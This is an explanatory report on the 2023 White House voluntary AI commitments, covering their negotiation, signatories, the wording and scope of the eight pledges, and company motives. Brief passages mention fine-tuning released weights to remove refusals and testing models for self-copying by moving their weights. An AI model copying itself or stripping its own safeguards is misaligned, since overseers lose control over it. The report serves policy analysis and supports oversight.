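# How the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments grew from seven to fifteen companies

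## How the commitments came about and who signed when

The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments are eight pledges on safety, security and trust that AI companies made to President Joe Biden's administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft, help outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The pledges had no basis in statute. Diamond (2023) reported for CNN, in *Leading AI companies commit to outside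 testing of AI systems*, that White House officials acknowledged on the day of the first announcement that they had no mechanism to enforce the pledges.

### Models, weights, red-teaming and the frontier

The pledges deal mainly with generative models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of examples how to produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one. Specialists call the large general-purpose ones foundation models, because a developer trains the model once, at great expense, and many different products can run on it. A company can therefore sell AI products without training a large model itself, as several of the companies that signed in September 2023 mostly did.

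Model weights are the numbers that training produces. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023) collects comments by staff at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Tim Fist described the weights as a software file listing billions to trillions of numbers. These numbers represent the connections between the system's artificial neurons and contain everything the model can do. Anyone who has the file can run the model. They can also train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning, to bring back behaviour that the developer had tried to suppress, such as help with building a bomb. Fist added that training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, which gave companies a commercial reason to guard the weights regardless of what they promised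 the government.

Red-teaming means testing a model or system by trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, then try to persuade it if it refuses. The testing is internal if the company's own staff do it and external if independent people do. Most of the seven companies already ran internal exercises in July 2023, Diamond reported, but until then they had not all committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release.

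The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. In July 2023 the best general-purpose system, in Fist's judgement, was OpenAI's GPT-4, and few organisations had the expertise and supercomputers to build anything comparable. The frontier moves whenever a developer produces a better model, so a promise about "frontier" systems covers different models from one year to the next.

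### From the May meeting to the July announcement

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the administration's AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile from the autumn of 2023, traces his alarm to a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up. They told him that society had already lost its first contest with AI, over social media, and that new generative tools would soon be able to clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed drew the same comparison with social media in July, when he told CNN that the technology industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off oversight.

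On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four companies at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Biden "dropped by", according to the White House (2023) readout. They discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate and verify the systems' safety, and how to secure them against attack. The July pledges later covered all three subjects. At the May meeting, the chief executives committed only to further talks with the administration.

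According to the Politico profile, the White House told the companies in May to come back within a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry, and Reed's office then worked with them to assemble a document of what they might agree to. Diamond described several months of back-and-forth between the companies and the White House, with advice from AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry, whom he did not name. The two accounts are largely consistent, but neither identifies who wrote which passage. By 20 June, when Biden met AI experts in San Francisco, senior White House officials were discussing AI two or three times a week while they tried to secure commitments from the companies, an official said in The Hill's *Biden meets with AI experts on managing risks* (2023).

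It is less clear how the White House chose these seven companies. Neither Diamond nor the Politico profile explains the choice, and the administration's fact sheet of 21 July gives no criterion beyond the phrase "leading AI companies", though a fuller account may exist elsewhere. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the day before the May meeting, an official described the four firms attending only as "at the forefront of AI innovation". Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined between May and July. Fist observed that the seven included most of the organisations able to build frontier systems, so frontier capability is the most likely criterion, though this is an inference from the list.

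The announcement was made in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on 21 July. Good Morning America (2023) identified the executives who stood beside Biden: Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Amodei of Anthropic, Kent Walker of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In the accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the pledges "a critical step" and promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Reed told CNN that the commitments were "a bridge to where we need to go" and that external red-teaming could prepare the ground for a government regulator or licensing body to do the same testing. Zients, the chief of staff, also spoke of going beyond the pledges, by using every lever of the federal government and working with Congress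 on legislation, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023).

The administration also presented the commitments as a diplomatic project. It said it had consulted twenty governments: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in Europe; Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas; Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Kenya and Nigeria in Africa. The fact sheet contains nothing on what any of them asked for or changed. Michael Depp, one of Fist's colleagues, found it conspicuous that other countries had not yet issued similar commitments after so many conversations.

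### First reactions

The companies welcomed the commitments. Clegg called them an important first step and a model for other governments. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that Smith went beyond the text by offering Microsoft's support for a licensing regime for highly capable models. Suleyman, whose company was the youngest and smallest of the seven, wrote on Twitter of a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat. In a later version of the AP story, Macau Daily Times' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, he also said it was significant that such fierce competitors had come together.

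Even the friendlier commentators outside the companies treated the pledges as a beginning. Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of Fist's think tank, thought they were valuable only if binding regulation followed. He also saw a "gaping hole" in the provision on model weights, since it left companies free to publish weights on purpose. After Meta released Llama 2 that same week, someone put an uncensored variant online within a day. Fist wanted a mechanism through which companies could prove that they had kept a particular promise. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praised the commitment to test before release rather than wait for problems to appear in public use, but urged Congress to legislate because nobody could enforce it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI,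 argued that voluntary efforts help organisations learn how to arrange themselves internally to govern AI.

Others doubted that the pledges would change much. The New York Times report of 21 July, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who thought the promises already reflected the companies' existing practices. Its reporters judged the terms to be largely "the lowest common denominator", which each firm could interpret differently. This description fits several of the pledges, including the one on securing model weights, but it is hard to reconcile with Diamond's finding that not all seven companies had previously promised external testing.

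Some critics were as troubled by who had shaped the text as by its content. Brandie Nonnecke, the founding director of the Citris Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted a hand in writing "the test by which they will be graded". She contrasted the American reliance on voluntary measures with the comprehensive law the European Union was then preparing. In the same article, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the commitments were vague. By contrast, O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared the regulation under discussion would favour rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply.

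James Steyer, the chief executive of the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, commended the White House but warned that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Reed, who ran the negotiations, had worked with Steyer's organisation before joining the Biden administration, and the two men had written an essay together against the immunity that American law gives online platforms for what their users post. Both wanted legislation, and Reed defended the pledges as a way to get it.

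### The September signatories and Apple

In July an official told CNN that the administration would welcome other companies. Zients spoke of a "next round of commitments" in Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), although he seems to have meant new promises to match new technology rather than new signatories. On 12 September Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo convened eight more companies at the White House. NPR (2023) noted that executives of some of the biggest AI developers were due at a closed-door forum with senators the next day. In its September fact sheet the White House used Reed's image, calling the commitments "an important bridge to government action". It repeated the list of twenty consulted governments without adding any, and it summarised the eight pledges in almost the same words as in July, although the text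 that the eight companies signed had a different scope.

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Fifteen companies had signed the commitments by then, and Apple joined them in July 2024.

| Company | Main business in 2023 | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Online retailer and cloud provider, with language models of its own in development | 21 July 2023 |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer (Claude) | 21 July 2023 |
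| Google | Search and cloud company, frontier developer (PaLM 2, Bard) | 21 July 2023 |
| Inflection | Start-up that trained models for its chatbot, Pi | 21 July 2023 |
| Meta | Social media company, developer of the Llama models | 21 July 2023 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud company, OpenAI's main investor | 21 July 2023 |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer (GPT-4, ChatGPT) | 21 July 2023 |
| Adobe | Vendor of design software, with an image generator (Firefly) | 12 September 2023 |
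| Cohere | Smaller maker of language models for businesses | 12 September 2023 |
| IBM | Vendor of business software and consulting | 12 September 2023 |
| Nvidia | Maker of the chips on which most developers train models | 12 September 2023 |
| Palantir | Vendor of data-analysis software to governments and companies | 12 September 2023 |
| Salesforce | Vendor of software for sales and customer service | 12 September 2023 |
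| Scale AI | Data labeller, preparing training data for other developers | 12 September 2023 |
| Stability AI | Smaller model maker (the image generator Stable Diffusion) | 12 September 2023 |
| Apple | Maker of phones and computers | 26 July 2024 |

The July signatories were all American companies, and nearly all of them either trained models at or close to the frontier or, like Microsoft, had privileged access to another company's. Amazon is a doubtful fit, since it mattered in the field more for its data centres than for its own models. The September signatories were much more varied. Cohere, in Toronto, and Stability AI, in London, made models as their main business, though their models did not rival GPT-4 across the full range of tasks. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also trained some models but earned their money from chips, software or services, while Palantir and Scale AI mostly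 supplied tools and data to organisations that used or built AI.

Promising to have outsiders attack a new model before its release is a substantial commitment for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is much less clear what that promise requires of a data labeller, or of a software vendor whose product runs on another company's model. Fist had anticipated part of this difficulty in July, when he wrote that commitments on narrower systems would be nearly impossible to secure from all the relevant companies, because so many more of them could build such systems. Seven weeks later, the White House had commitments from eight more companies, a small fraction of the firms he had in mind.

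## What the July and September texts required

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the July signatories' pledges. It opens with a page of principles and then lists eight commitments. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which contains the September signatories' pledges, has only the list. Each commitment has a heading and at least a paragraph of detail, and the eight headings are identical in both documents. In several cases the detail commits the companies to less than the heading suggests, so anyone who reads only the headings will overestimate what the companies agreed to.

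### The red-teaming commitment

In the first heading, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming" covering subjects that include misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. In the paragraph underneath, they acknowledge that methods for evaluating models are still being researched. They promise to advance that research and to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The regime must include "drawing on independent domain experts", who might include virologists able to judge whether a chatbot's laboratory advice would work. The companies therefore promised outsiders some part in the testing, but the text does not clearly require outsiders to test every model, and the paragraph does not give them a role in every risk area.

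In designing the programme, the companies undertake to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a system could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon.
- Cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting flaws in software. The companies may bear in mind that these capabilities also serve defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so a tester who finds them has not necessarily found a fault.
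- The effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including the capacity to control physical systems. A model that can only write text poses different risks once it can operate a browser or a machine.
- The capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate", for instance by moving their own weights to another computer and running there.
- Societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

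The list omits nuclear weapons, although governments usually group them with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the signatories on their public record, includes nuclear threats in its summary of this commitment, but the word "nuclear" appears in neither the July nor the September text. The list also omits persuasion and deception. The heading's general reference to "misuse" could cover all of these, but the companies did not promise them particular attention.

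As part of the same commitment, the companies promise to continue research on AI safety, including how models reach their decisions and how to make models harder to misuse. They also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the public reports that the sixth commitment requires.

The texts leave open much of what would make such testing demanding. They set no minimum number of testers or hours. They don't define "independent", so a company could count a consultant whom it selects, pays and binds to secrecy. They also don't specify testers' access to the model, which can determine what they find. A tester who has only the public chat window sees a model that may refuse dangerous requests. A tester with a version from before refusal training can measure what the model is able to do, and one with the weights can check how easily further training removes the refusals. A company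 could offer any of these kinds of access and describe the exercise as external red-teaming.

The testing commitment also does not explicitly require testing before release, although news reports in July 2023 described it that way. The best support for that reading within the list is the sixth commitment, under which companies publish the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Such testing has little purpose unless it comes before deployment. The July document's opening page offers stronger support. There the White House wrote that companies must make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means subjecting them to external testing. The September document has no opening page or equivalent sentence. Testing before release is therefore a fair reading of both lists, but neither specifies how long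 before, so a week of access to a finished model would satisfy either list as well as six months of access during training.

Neither list contains a rule on what a company must do after a bad test result. A company could discover that its model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, describe the finding in its public report, and release the model anyway without breaching the red-teaming commitment. The July statement about safe products comes closest to a rule against this, but it appears in the administration's account of the principles behind the commitments, not in the numbered list, and it includes no test of what counts as safe.

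### The other seven commitments

The second commitment covers sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies agree to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency. According to the text, the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information, so the companies firmly commit to taking part in a forum but not to sharing information through it.

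Under the third commitment, the companies treat the weights of unreleased models in scope as core intellectual property. They limit access to staff whose jobs require it, store the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with how they protect their most valuable secrets. The standard therefore depends on each company's existing practice, and, as Scharre complained in July, the commitment does not restrict a company that publishes its weights on purpose.

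The fourth commitment covers flaws that remain after red-teaming. The companies agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty. The commitment sets no minimum reward and does not require companies to fix the reported flaws or to refrain from suing the people who report them.

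The fifth commitment requires watermarks, provenance data or both for AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a company's own system made a given piece of content. It does not cover text, the default voices of AI assistants, or content that people can readily distinguish from reality. It applies to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, but sets no deadline for developing one.

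The sixth commitment is to publish a report for every "new significant model public release" in scope. The report covers the model's capabilities, limitations, effects on society, and suitable and unsuitable uses, along with the company's safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if it judges that disclosing them would be irresponsible.

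In the seventh commitment, the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. They "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The text includes no budget, staffing level or result that an outsider could use to check whether a company had kept the commitment.

Under the heading of the eighth commitment, the companies are to develop and deploy frontier systems for society's greatest challenges. The detailed text requires only that they support research and development on such systems, for challenges such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The companies also promise to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand AI.

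### What changed between July and September

The third to eighth commitments are identical in the two documents. The texts differ only in the opening page, the introduction to the list, the scope clause and the first two commitments.

| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening page of principles | Present, with the statement on safety before release and a call for binding law | Absent |
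| Subject of the commitments | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Responsibilities of different companies | No provision | Depend on each company's role and each system's capabilities |
| Scope clause | Models more powerful than the industry frontier | Models more powerful than the signing company's own best |
| Red-teaming in general | No qualification | "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |
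| The five risk areas | Significant attention to all five | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Sharing information through a forum | No qualification | The same phrase on privacy laws, regulations and contracts |

The new references to privacy laws and regulations add almost nothing, because the July commitments were already "consistent with existing laws and regulations". The reference to contracts matters more. A software vendor may have agreed with its model supplier not to probe the model in certain ways, or with its customers to keep their data out of any test or exchange. Under the September wording, the vendor can honour those agreements first, and since companies negotiate their own contracts, they partly set this limit themselves. The new phrase is oddly placed in the red-teaming commitment. It was presumably meant to limit what the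 companies promise to do, but it qualifies what they "understand" about the importance of testing.

The September text's narrower description of its subject affects companies that sell older kinds of AI. A program that scores loan applications or flags suspicious payments need not be a generative model, so a data-analysis firm such as Palantir could reasonably regard such products as entirely outside the September text. The July introduction's general reference to AI technology covered them, but the scope clause excluded them from the more specific commitments.

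### The scope clauses

Under the scope clause in both documents, commitments that refer to particular models cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful" than a stated baseline. The July baseline is "the current industry frontier". As an example, the text gives models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The September text instead uses "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

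The five commitments on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, provenance and public reporting contain the words "in scope" or "within scope". The other three, on information sharing, societal research and society's greatest challenges, do not. A company with no model in scope would therefore be bound only by those three, which are the hardest to check and contain almost none of the specific requirements.

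To see the difference between the clauses, suppose the best model released by anyone scores 80 and a company's own best scores 60. The company then releases two models, one scoring 70 and the other 55.

| New model | July text (must exceed 80) | September text (must exceed 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 70 | Outside | In scope |
| Scores 55 | Outside | Outside |

Under the July text, the company could launch its strongest model yet without having to commission any external red-teaming. Under the September text, all five scoped commitments apply to the launch at 70. The model at 55 is out of scope under both texts, even if it is the cheaper product that most customers end up using. The order of release also matters if the September threshold rises with the company's progress. The threshold would then be 70 after the first launch, so a later model at 65 would be out of scope, although it would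 have been in scope had it come first.

For a company already at the frontier, the two clauses usually cover the same models, because its own best model is also the industry's best. For other companies, the September clause covers more models. The exception arises because the July clause compares a new model with those already "released", while the September clause compares it with those the company has "produced". For example, a leading developer might keep a model rated 85 for internal use when the best released model is rated 80. If it then releases a smaller version rated 82, the July text covers that version because it exceeds every released model, but the September text does not because the company has already produced a better one. None of the September signatories was in that position in 2023, but several July signatories could be.

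Both clauses depend on the phrase "overall more powerful", but neither document explains how to measure power or who decides. A specialised model could be the best in existence at designing proteins or breaking into computers and still be weaker overall than a general chatbot. It could then fall outside the companies' promise to test for biological and cyber risks. The clauses also define scope for models, while the commitments on bounties and provenance concern systems, meaning the products built around models. Presumably a system is in scope if the model inside it is. There is no benchmark for sound or video either, as the only named model that generates media is DALL-E 2, which makes still images.

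### A fixed or a moving frontier

The scope of the July clause depends on which date "current" refers to. If it refers to July 2023, the named models set a fixed threshold, and every later model better than GPT-4 is in scope. If it refers to the day a company releases its model, only a model better than everything then available is in scope.

The wording gives some support to both a fixed bar and a moving one. A list of named models suits a fixed bar, because a company in July 2023 could see from it exactly what it had to exceed. But the names follow an "e.g.", so they are only examples, and a frontier moves by nature. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and over a long period a fixed bar would cover models that nobody would place at the frontier.

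Scores published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, show how much depends on the choice. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, into one number for each language model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 in its March 2023 version scores 125.8. Applied to some of the July signatories' later models, the two readings give these results:

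| Model | Company | Released | Score | Best earlier score | Above GPT-4 (fixed bar) | Above all earlier models (moving bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 117.9 | 125.8 | No | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 2023 | 116.7 | 125.8 | No | No |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 122.5 | 127.6 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | Yes | No |
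| Nova Pro | Amazon | December 2024 | 123.7 | 136.6 | No | No |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 131.0 | 136.6 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.9 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 | 157.9 | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | 161.3 | Yes | No |

With a fixed bar, nearly every flagship model from mid-2024 onwards is in scope, though Amazon's Nova Pro and several earlier flagships are not. Many small models are also in scope. For example, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 as a smaller version of its main model, scores 126.9. The exact level of the fixed bar is uncertain because the clause contains no version numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.7, and using it as the bar would bring Llama 3-70B and Nova Pro into scope.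 But a model must exceed *any* released model, so the stronger March version is the better choice.

If the bar rises with each new leading model, the commitments cover far fewer models. GPT-4 kept the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. By this measure, no language model came into scope in the first seven months after the July announcement. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead from then until June 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On this reading, four of the seven July signatories (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection) would have released no language model that they had promised to red-team.

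Meta's best score rose by more than 21 points between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, yet Muse Spark was about three points short of the record and so outside the scope of the July text. If Meta had signed in September instead, Muse Spark would have been in scope as the company's most powerful model so far. A company that stays a steady distance behind the leaders never enters the July scope, however quickly it improves. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI, so a developer one year behind would have to gain about 28 points in a year to catch up.

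The moving reading is also hard to apply. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a developer that began two months of red-teaming on a record-breaking model could see it fall out of scope before the tests were finished, because a rival had released a better one. The duty to protect unreleased weights would lapse in the same way, although a thief could still do as much harm with them.

One index is not enough to determine which models were in scope, and some of the results above are too close to be conclusive. Claude Fable 5 missed the record by 0.3 of a point, but Epoch's range of plausible scores for it is 158 to 169. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model in February 2026 but came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 higher. Llama 3.1-405B was one point short. Epoch ranks models by its central estimates, recalculates old scores as new results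 arrive, and describes its history of the lead as retrospective, so a company deciding on its tests in 2024 could not have looked up whether a model was in scope.

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for a score, and Inflection's only model in the table has no score, so its absence from the record-holders reflects missing data as much as weakness. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low despite great ability in its own field. The index covers only language models, so it can't show whether Amazon, Meta or Microsoft ever had the best image generator. It is also unclear whether a Microsoft product running on an OpenAI model counts as a release by Microsoft, OpenAI or both. The general pattern is still much more certain than the individual rankings, because Amazon's and Microsoft's best scores were about 13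 and 6 points below the record at the time of release, too far for a small correction to make either company a leader.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by judging each company on its flagship model, because the July text names several flagships and the September text refers to each company's most advanced model. This is a workable way to compare companies, and it is probably closer to what the public thought it had been promised. But it covers more models than the July text does if the frontier is taken to move over time, since many of those flagships would then be out of scope.

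### Different actors, different responsibilities

The September text has a wider scope clause for companies behind the frontier, but it also lightens what they must do. The commitments "recognize that different AI actors have different responsibilities", depending on their roles in developing AI and in the finished systems. How a company ranks and manages risks under each commitment also depends on the capabilities of each system.

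Some of this is common sense. Adobe's image generator is unlikely to copy itself to another computer, and the qualification about relevance means Adobe doesn't have to test for that. A company selling chips has released no model, holds no weights in connection with the sale and has no capabilities to report. As a chip supplier, Nvidia could therefore skip all five of the scoped commitments, but it also trains some models of its own, and for those it has the same responsibilities as any other developer. A company's responsibilities depend on its role in each product, so a signatory with many for one product can have none for another.

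Software vendors are a harder case. Suppose Salesforce builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. It could plausibly leave the developer to test for biological and cyber risks, protect the weights, and report on the model's capabilities. Salesforce itself might check whether the assistant leaks customer records or treats some callers worse than others. But the sentence does not list these roles, specify which commitments go with each, or require a vendor to confirm that its supplier has done the rest.

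The scope clause also does not require the more powerful model to be the vendor's own. Epoch gives Salesforce's XGen-7B, released in June 2023, a score of 92.0, and GPT-4 was far more powerful. On a literal reading, an assistant running on GPT-4 would therefore be a "system within scope" for Salesforce, and Salesforce would owe a bounty for reports of its flaws. Salesforce could reply that the clause was meant for models a company makes itself, or that vendors have lighter duties, and the text supports either answer. Wang and colleagues found that some commitments looked inappropriate for some signatories, such as protecting model weights for companies that largely do not develop models. They recommended writing commitments for specific companies or for a specific layer of the supply chain, and stating which companies belong to that layer.

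Without such an assignment, two companies can both promise internal and external red-teaming, yet neither has to do any for the model underlying a product. OpenAI's red-teaming commitment did not apply to GPT-4, because the model was part of the frontier in July 2023 and did not exceed it. A vendor that launched a product on GPT-4 that October could argue that testing the model was the developer's responsibility and that it had released no new model itself.

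## Why eight more companies signed

The White House had first negotiated the pledge with the developers of the largest models, so a data labeller, a chipmaker and a vendor of design software had no obvious reason to join. None of the eight companies is known to have published a full account of its reasons. The available evidence consists of company posts, remarks to reporters and Senate testimony from the days around 12 September 2023, and a few later documents. Executives wrote most of this for officials and customers, so it is good evidence of the reasons they wanted to give in public but weaker evidence of why each company signed.

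### What the companies said

**Adobe.** In Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023), Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, said the company had worked on responsible AI for four years. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that develops ways to show when someone has made or edited content with AI. Rao said such initiatives needed "momentum from the White House". Adobe also urged the other signatories to back the FAIR Act, a proposed bill to protect people's rights to their digital likenesses.

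Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios (2023) within days of signing that he was pleased government and industry were acting early, before most businesses had adopted AI. He said business customers needed certain protections before they would adopt it, above all against a model absorbing one company's confidential data and leaking it to outsiders.

**Nvidia.** The company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified before a Senate subcommittee on the day of the signing. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) called the commitments "a solid start". He cited NeMo Guardrails, free software for steering a chatbot towards accurate and appropriate answers, and Nvidia's internal guidance on the risks of models. When Senator Amy Klobuchar mentioned the new pledge and asked what Nvidia had done to ensure responsible use of AI, Dally gave the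 same two examples, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023), a Washington government-relations firm.

Akash Jain, who ran Palantir's US government business, attended the White House meeting. In FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*, he praised open discussion as a basis for "enacting safeguards without stopping AI development". He also called good AI governance essential for open competition and American leadership.

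In Scale AI's *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), chief executive Alexandr Wang argued that developers can't make language models more capable without understanding the models' weaknesses. The post also described the company's testing business, including the platform it had built for a public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference that August.

**IBM, Salesforce and Stability AI.** Explanations from the day of signing are harder to find for these three. In written testimony to senators in May, IBM's Christina Montgomery (2023) said the surge of public attention "rightfully" raised serious questions about AI. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, wrote to a Senate subcommittee the same month, and in *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI* he argued for models that anyone can download and adapt. Both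 documents predate the July pledges, so they show what the companies wanted from Washington but not why they signed. Salesforce gave its account a year later, when it published a white paper on its progress and described trust as its "#1 value".

The statements contain almost no new promises. Most of the companies described work they were already doing and endorsed the general aim, and several also asked the government for something.

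### Influence on the coming rules

The companies signed when Washington seemed close to regulating their industry. The White House announced the same day that it was preparing an executive order, which Biden signed seven weeks later. Tech Policy Press reported that the hearing at which Dally testified coincided with a bill from the subcommittee's two leaders to deny AI companies the immunity that online platforms have for users' posts. On 13 September Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held a closed forum on AI regulation with technology executives. Saenz, in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, listed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those due to attend, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, also took part. Congress had passed nothing significant on AI by then, and Bartz (2023), in *Adobe, others join White House's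 voluntary commitments on AI*, reported for Reuters that the pledge was widely seen as a stopgap.

Several companies openly asked for particular rules. Adobe campaigned for the FAIR Act, and Dally proposed licences for AI services in high-risk sectors such as medicine and finance, which would put the main burden on whoever deploys AI in a clinic or a bank. He argued that existing law was enough for start-ups, and that no company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. The last point mattered to Nvidia commercially, because the United States had restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022 on roughly the opposite assumption. Cohere asked for obligations proportional to a developer's scale in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), its submission to a later session of Schumer's forum. That would put the main burden on its larger rivals.

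These requests show that the companies wanted to shape the rules, but not that they signed for that reason. IBM and Stability AI had given senators their views months earlier without making any pledge. Elon Musk was also on Saenz's list for the forum, although his new AI company, xAI, had not signed. Companies therefore didn't need to sign to be heard, though signing may have earned them some goodwill.

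The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the administration chose the date of the ceremony and Schumer chose the date of the forum. The coincidence may reflect official calendars more than corporate strategy. Companies' comments to the White House between July and October 2023 would be better evidence. If the signatories got changes to the draft order that other companies had requested without success, signing the pledge probably gave them influence. Lobbyists' quarterly disclosure reports would help less, since they list subjects and agencies but not what anyone said.

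The companies' public statements are more consistent with wanting to shape regulation than with wanting to prevent it. The White House's September version of the text they signed describes itself as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so on paper every signatory supported further rules. Jain wanted safeguards that would not stop development, and Dally wanted "clear, stable, and thoughtful regulation". Both positions fit a company that expects rules and wants tolerable ones. None of the eight publicly argued that the pledge made legislation unnecessary.

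### Reassuring customers and government buyers

Most of the eight sold AI to organisations rather than to the public. A senior official told Saenz that the new round covered a broader part of the industry, including companies doing "business to business" or creative work. A bank or hospital that buys such a product has to worry about leaked records, biased decisions and future regulation, and a pledge made at the White House might reassure a cautious buyer.

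Gomez came closest to describing this as a motive. He told Axios that official guidance on the safeguards for medical or legal uses would help Cohere and its customers feel comfortable about deployment. He was giving a reason to want regulation, which is only indirectly a reason to sign a pledge, but he directly linked government standards with sales.

The evidence for why IBM and Salesforce signed is circumstantial. On 31 August they announced a partnership to help businesses adopt "trustworthy AI" (IBM, 2023). A week later IBM previewed watsonx.governance, software for monitoring AI models, and in November it advertised the software as a way to prepare for coming safety and transparency regulations around the world. Salesforce presented a new AI assistant, Einstein Copilot, on the day it signed, and Adobe released its Firefly image generator for commercial use the day after. The companies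 had obviously planned these products long before the ceremony, but they had good reason that month to want customers to associate them with safe AI.

Scale AI had a different commercial interest. It sold testing, so every company that promised to have its models red-teamed was a possible customer. It wrote that success in keeping the commitments was "contingent on robust foundation model testing and evaluation".

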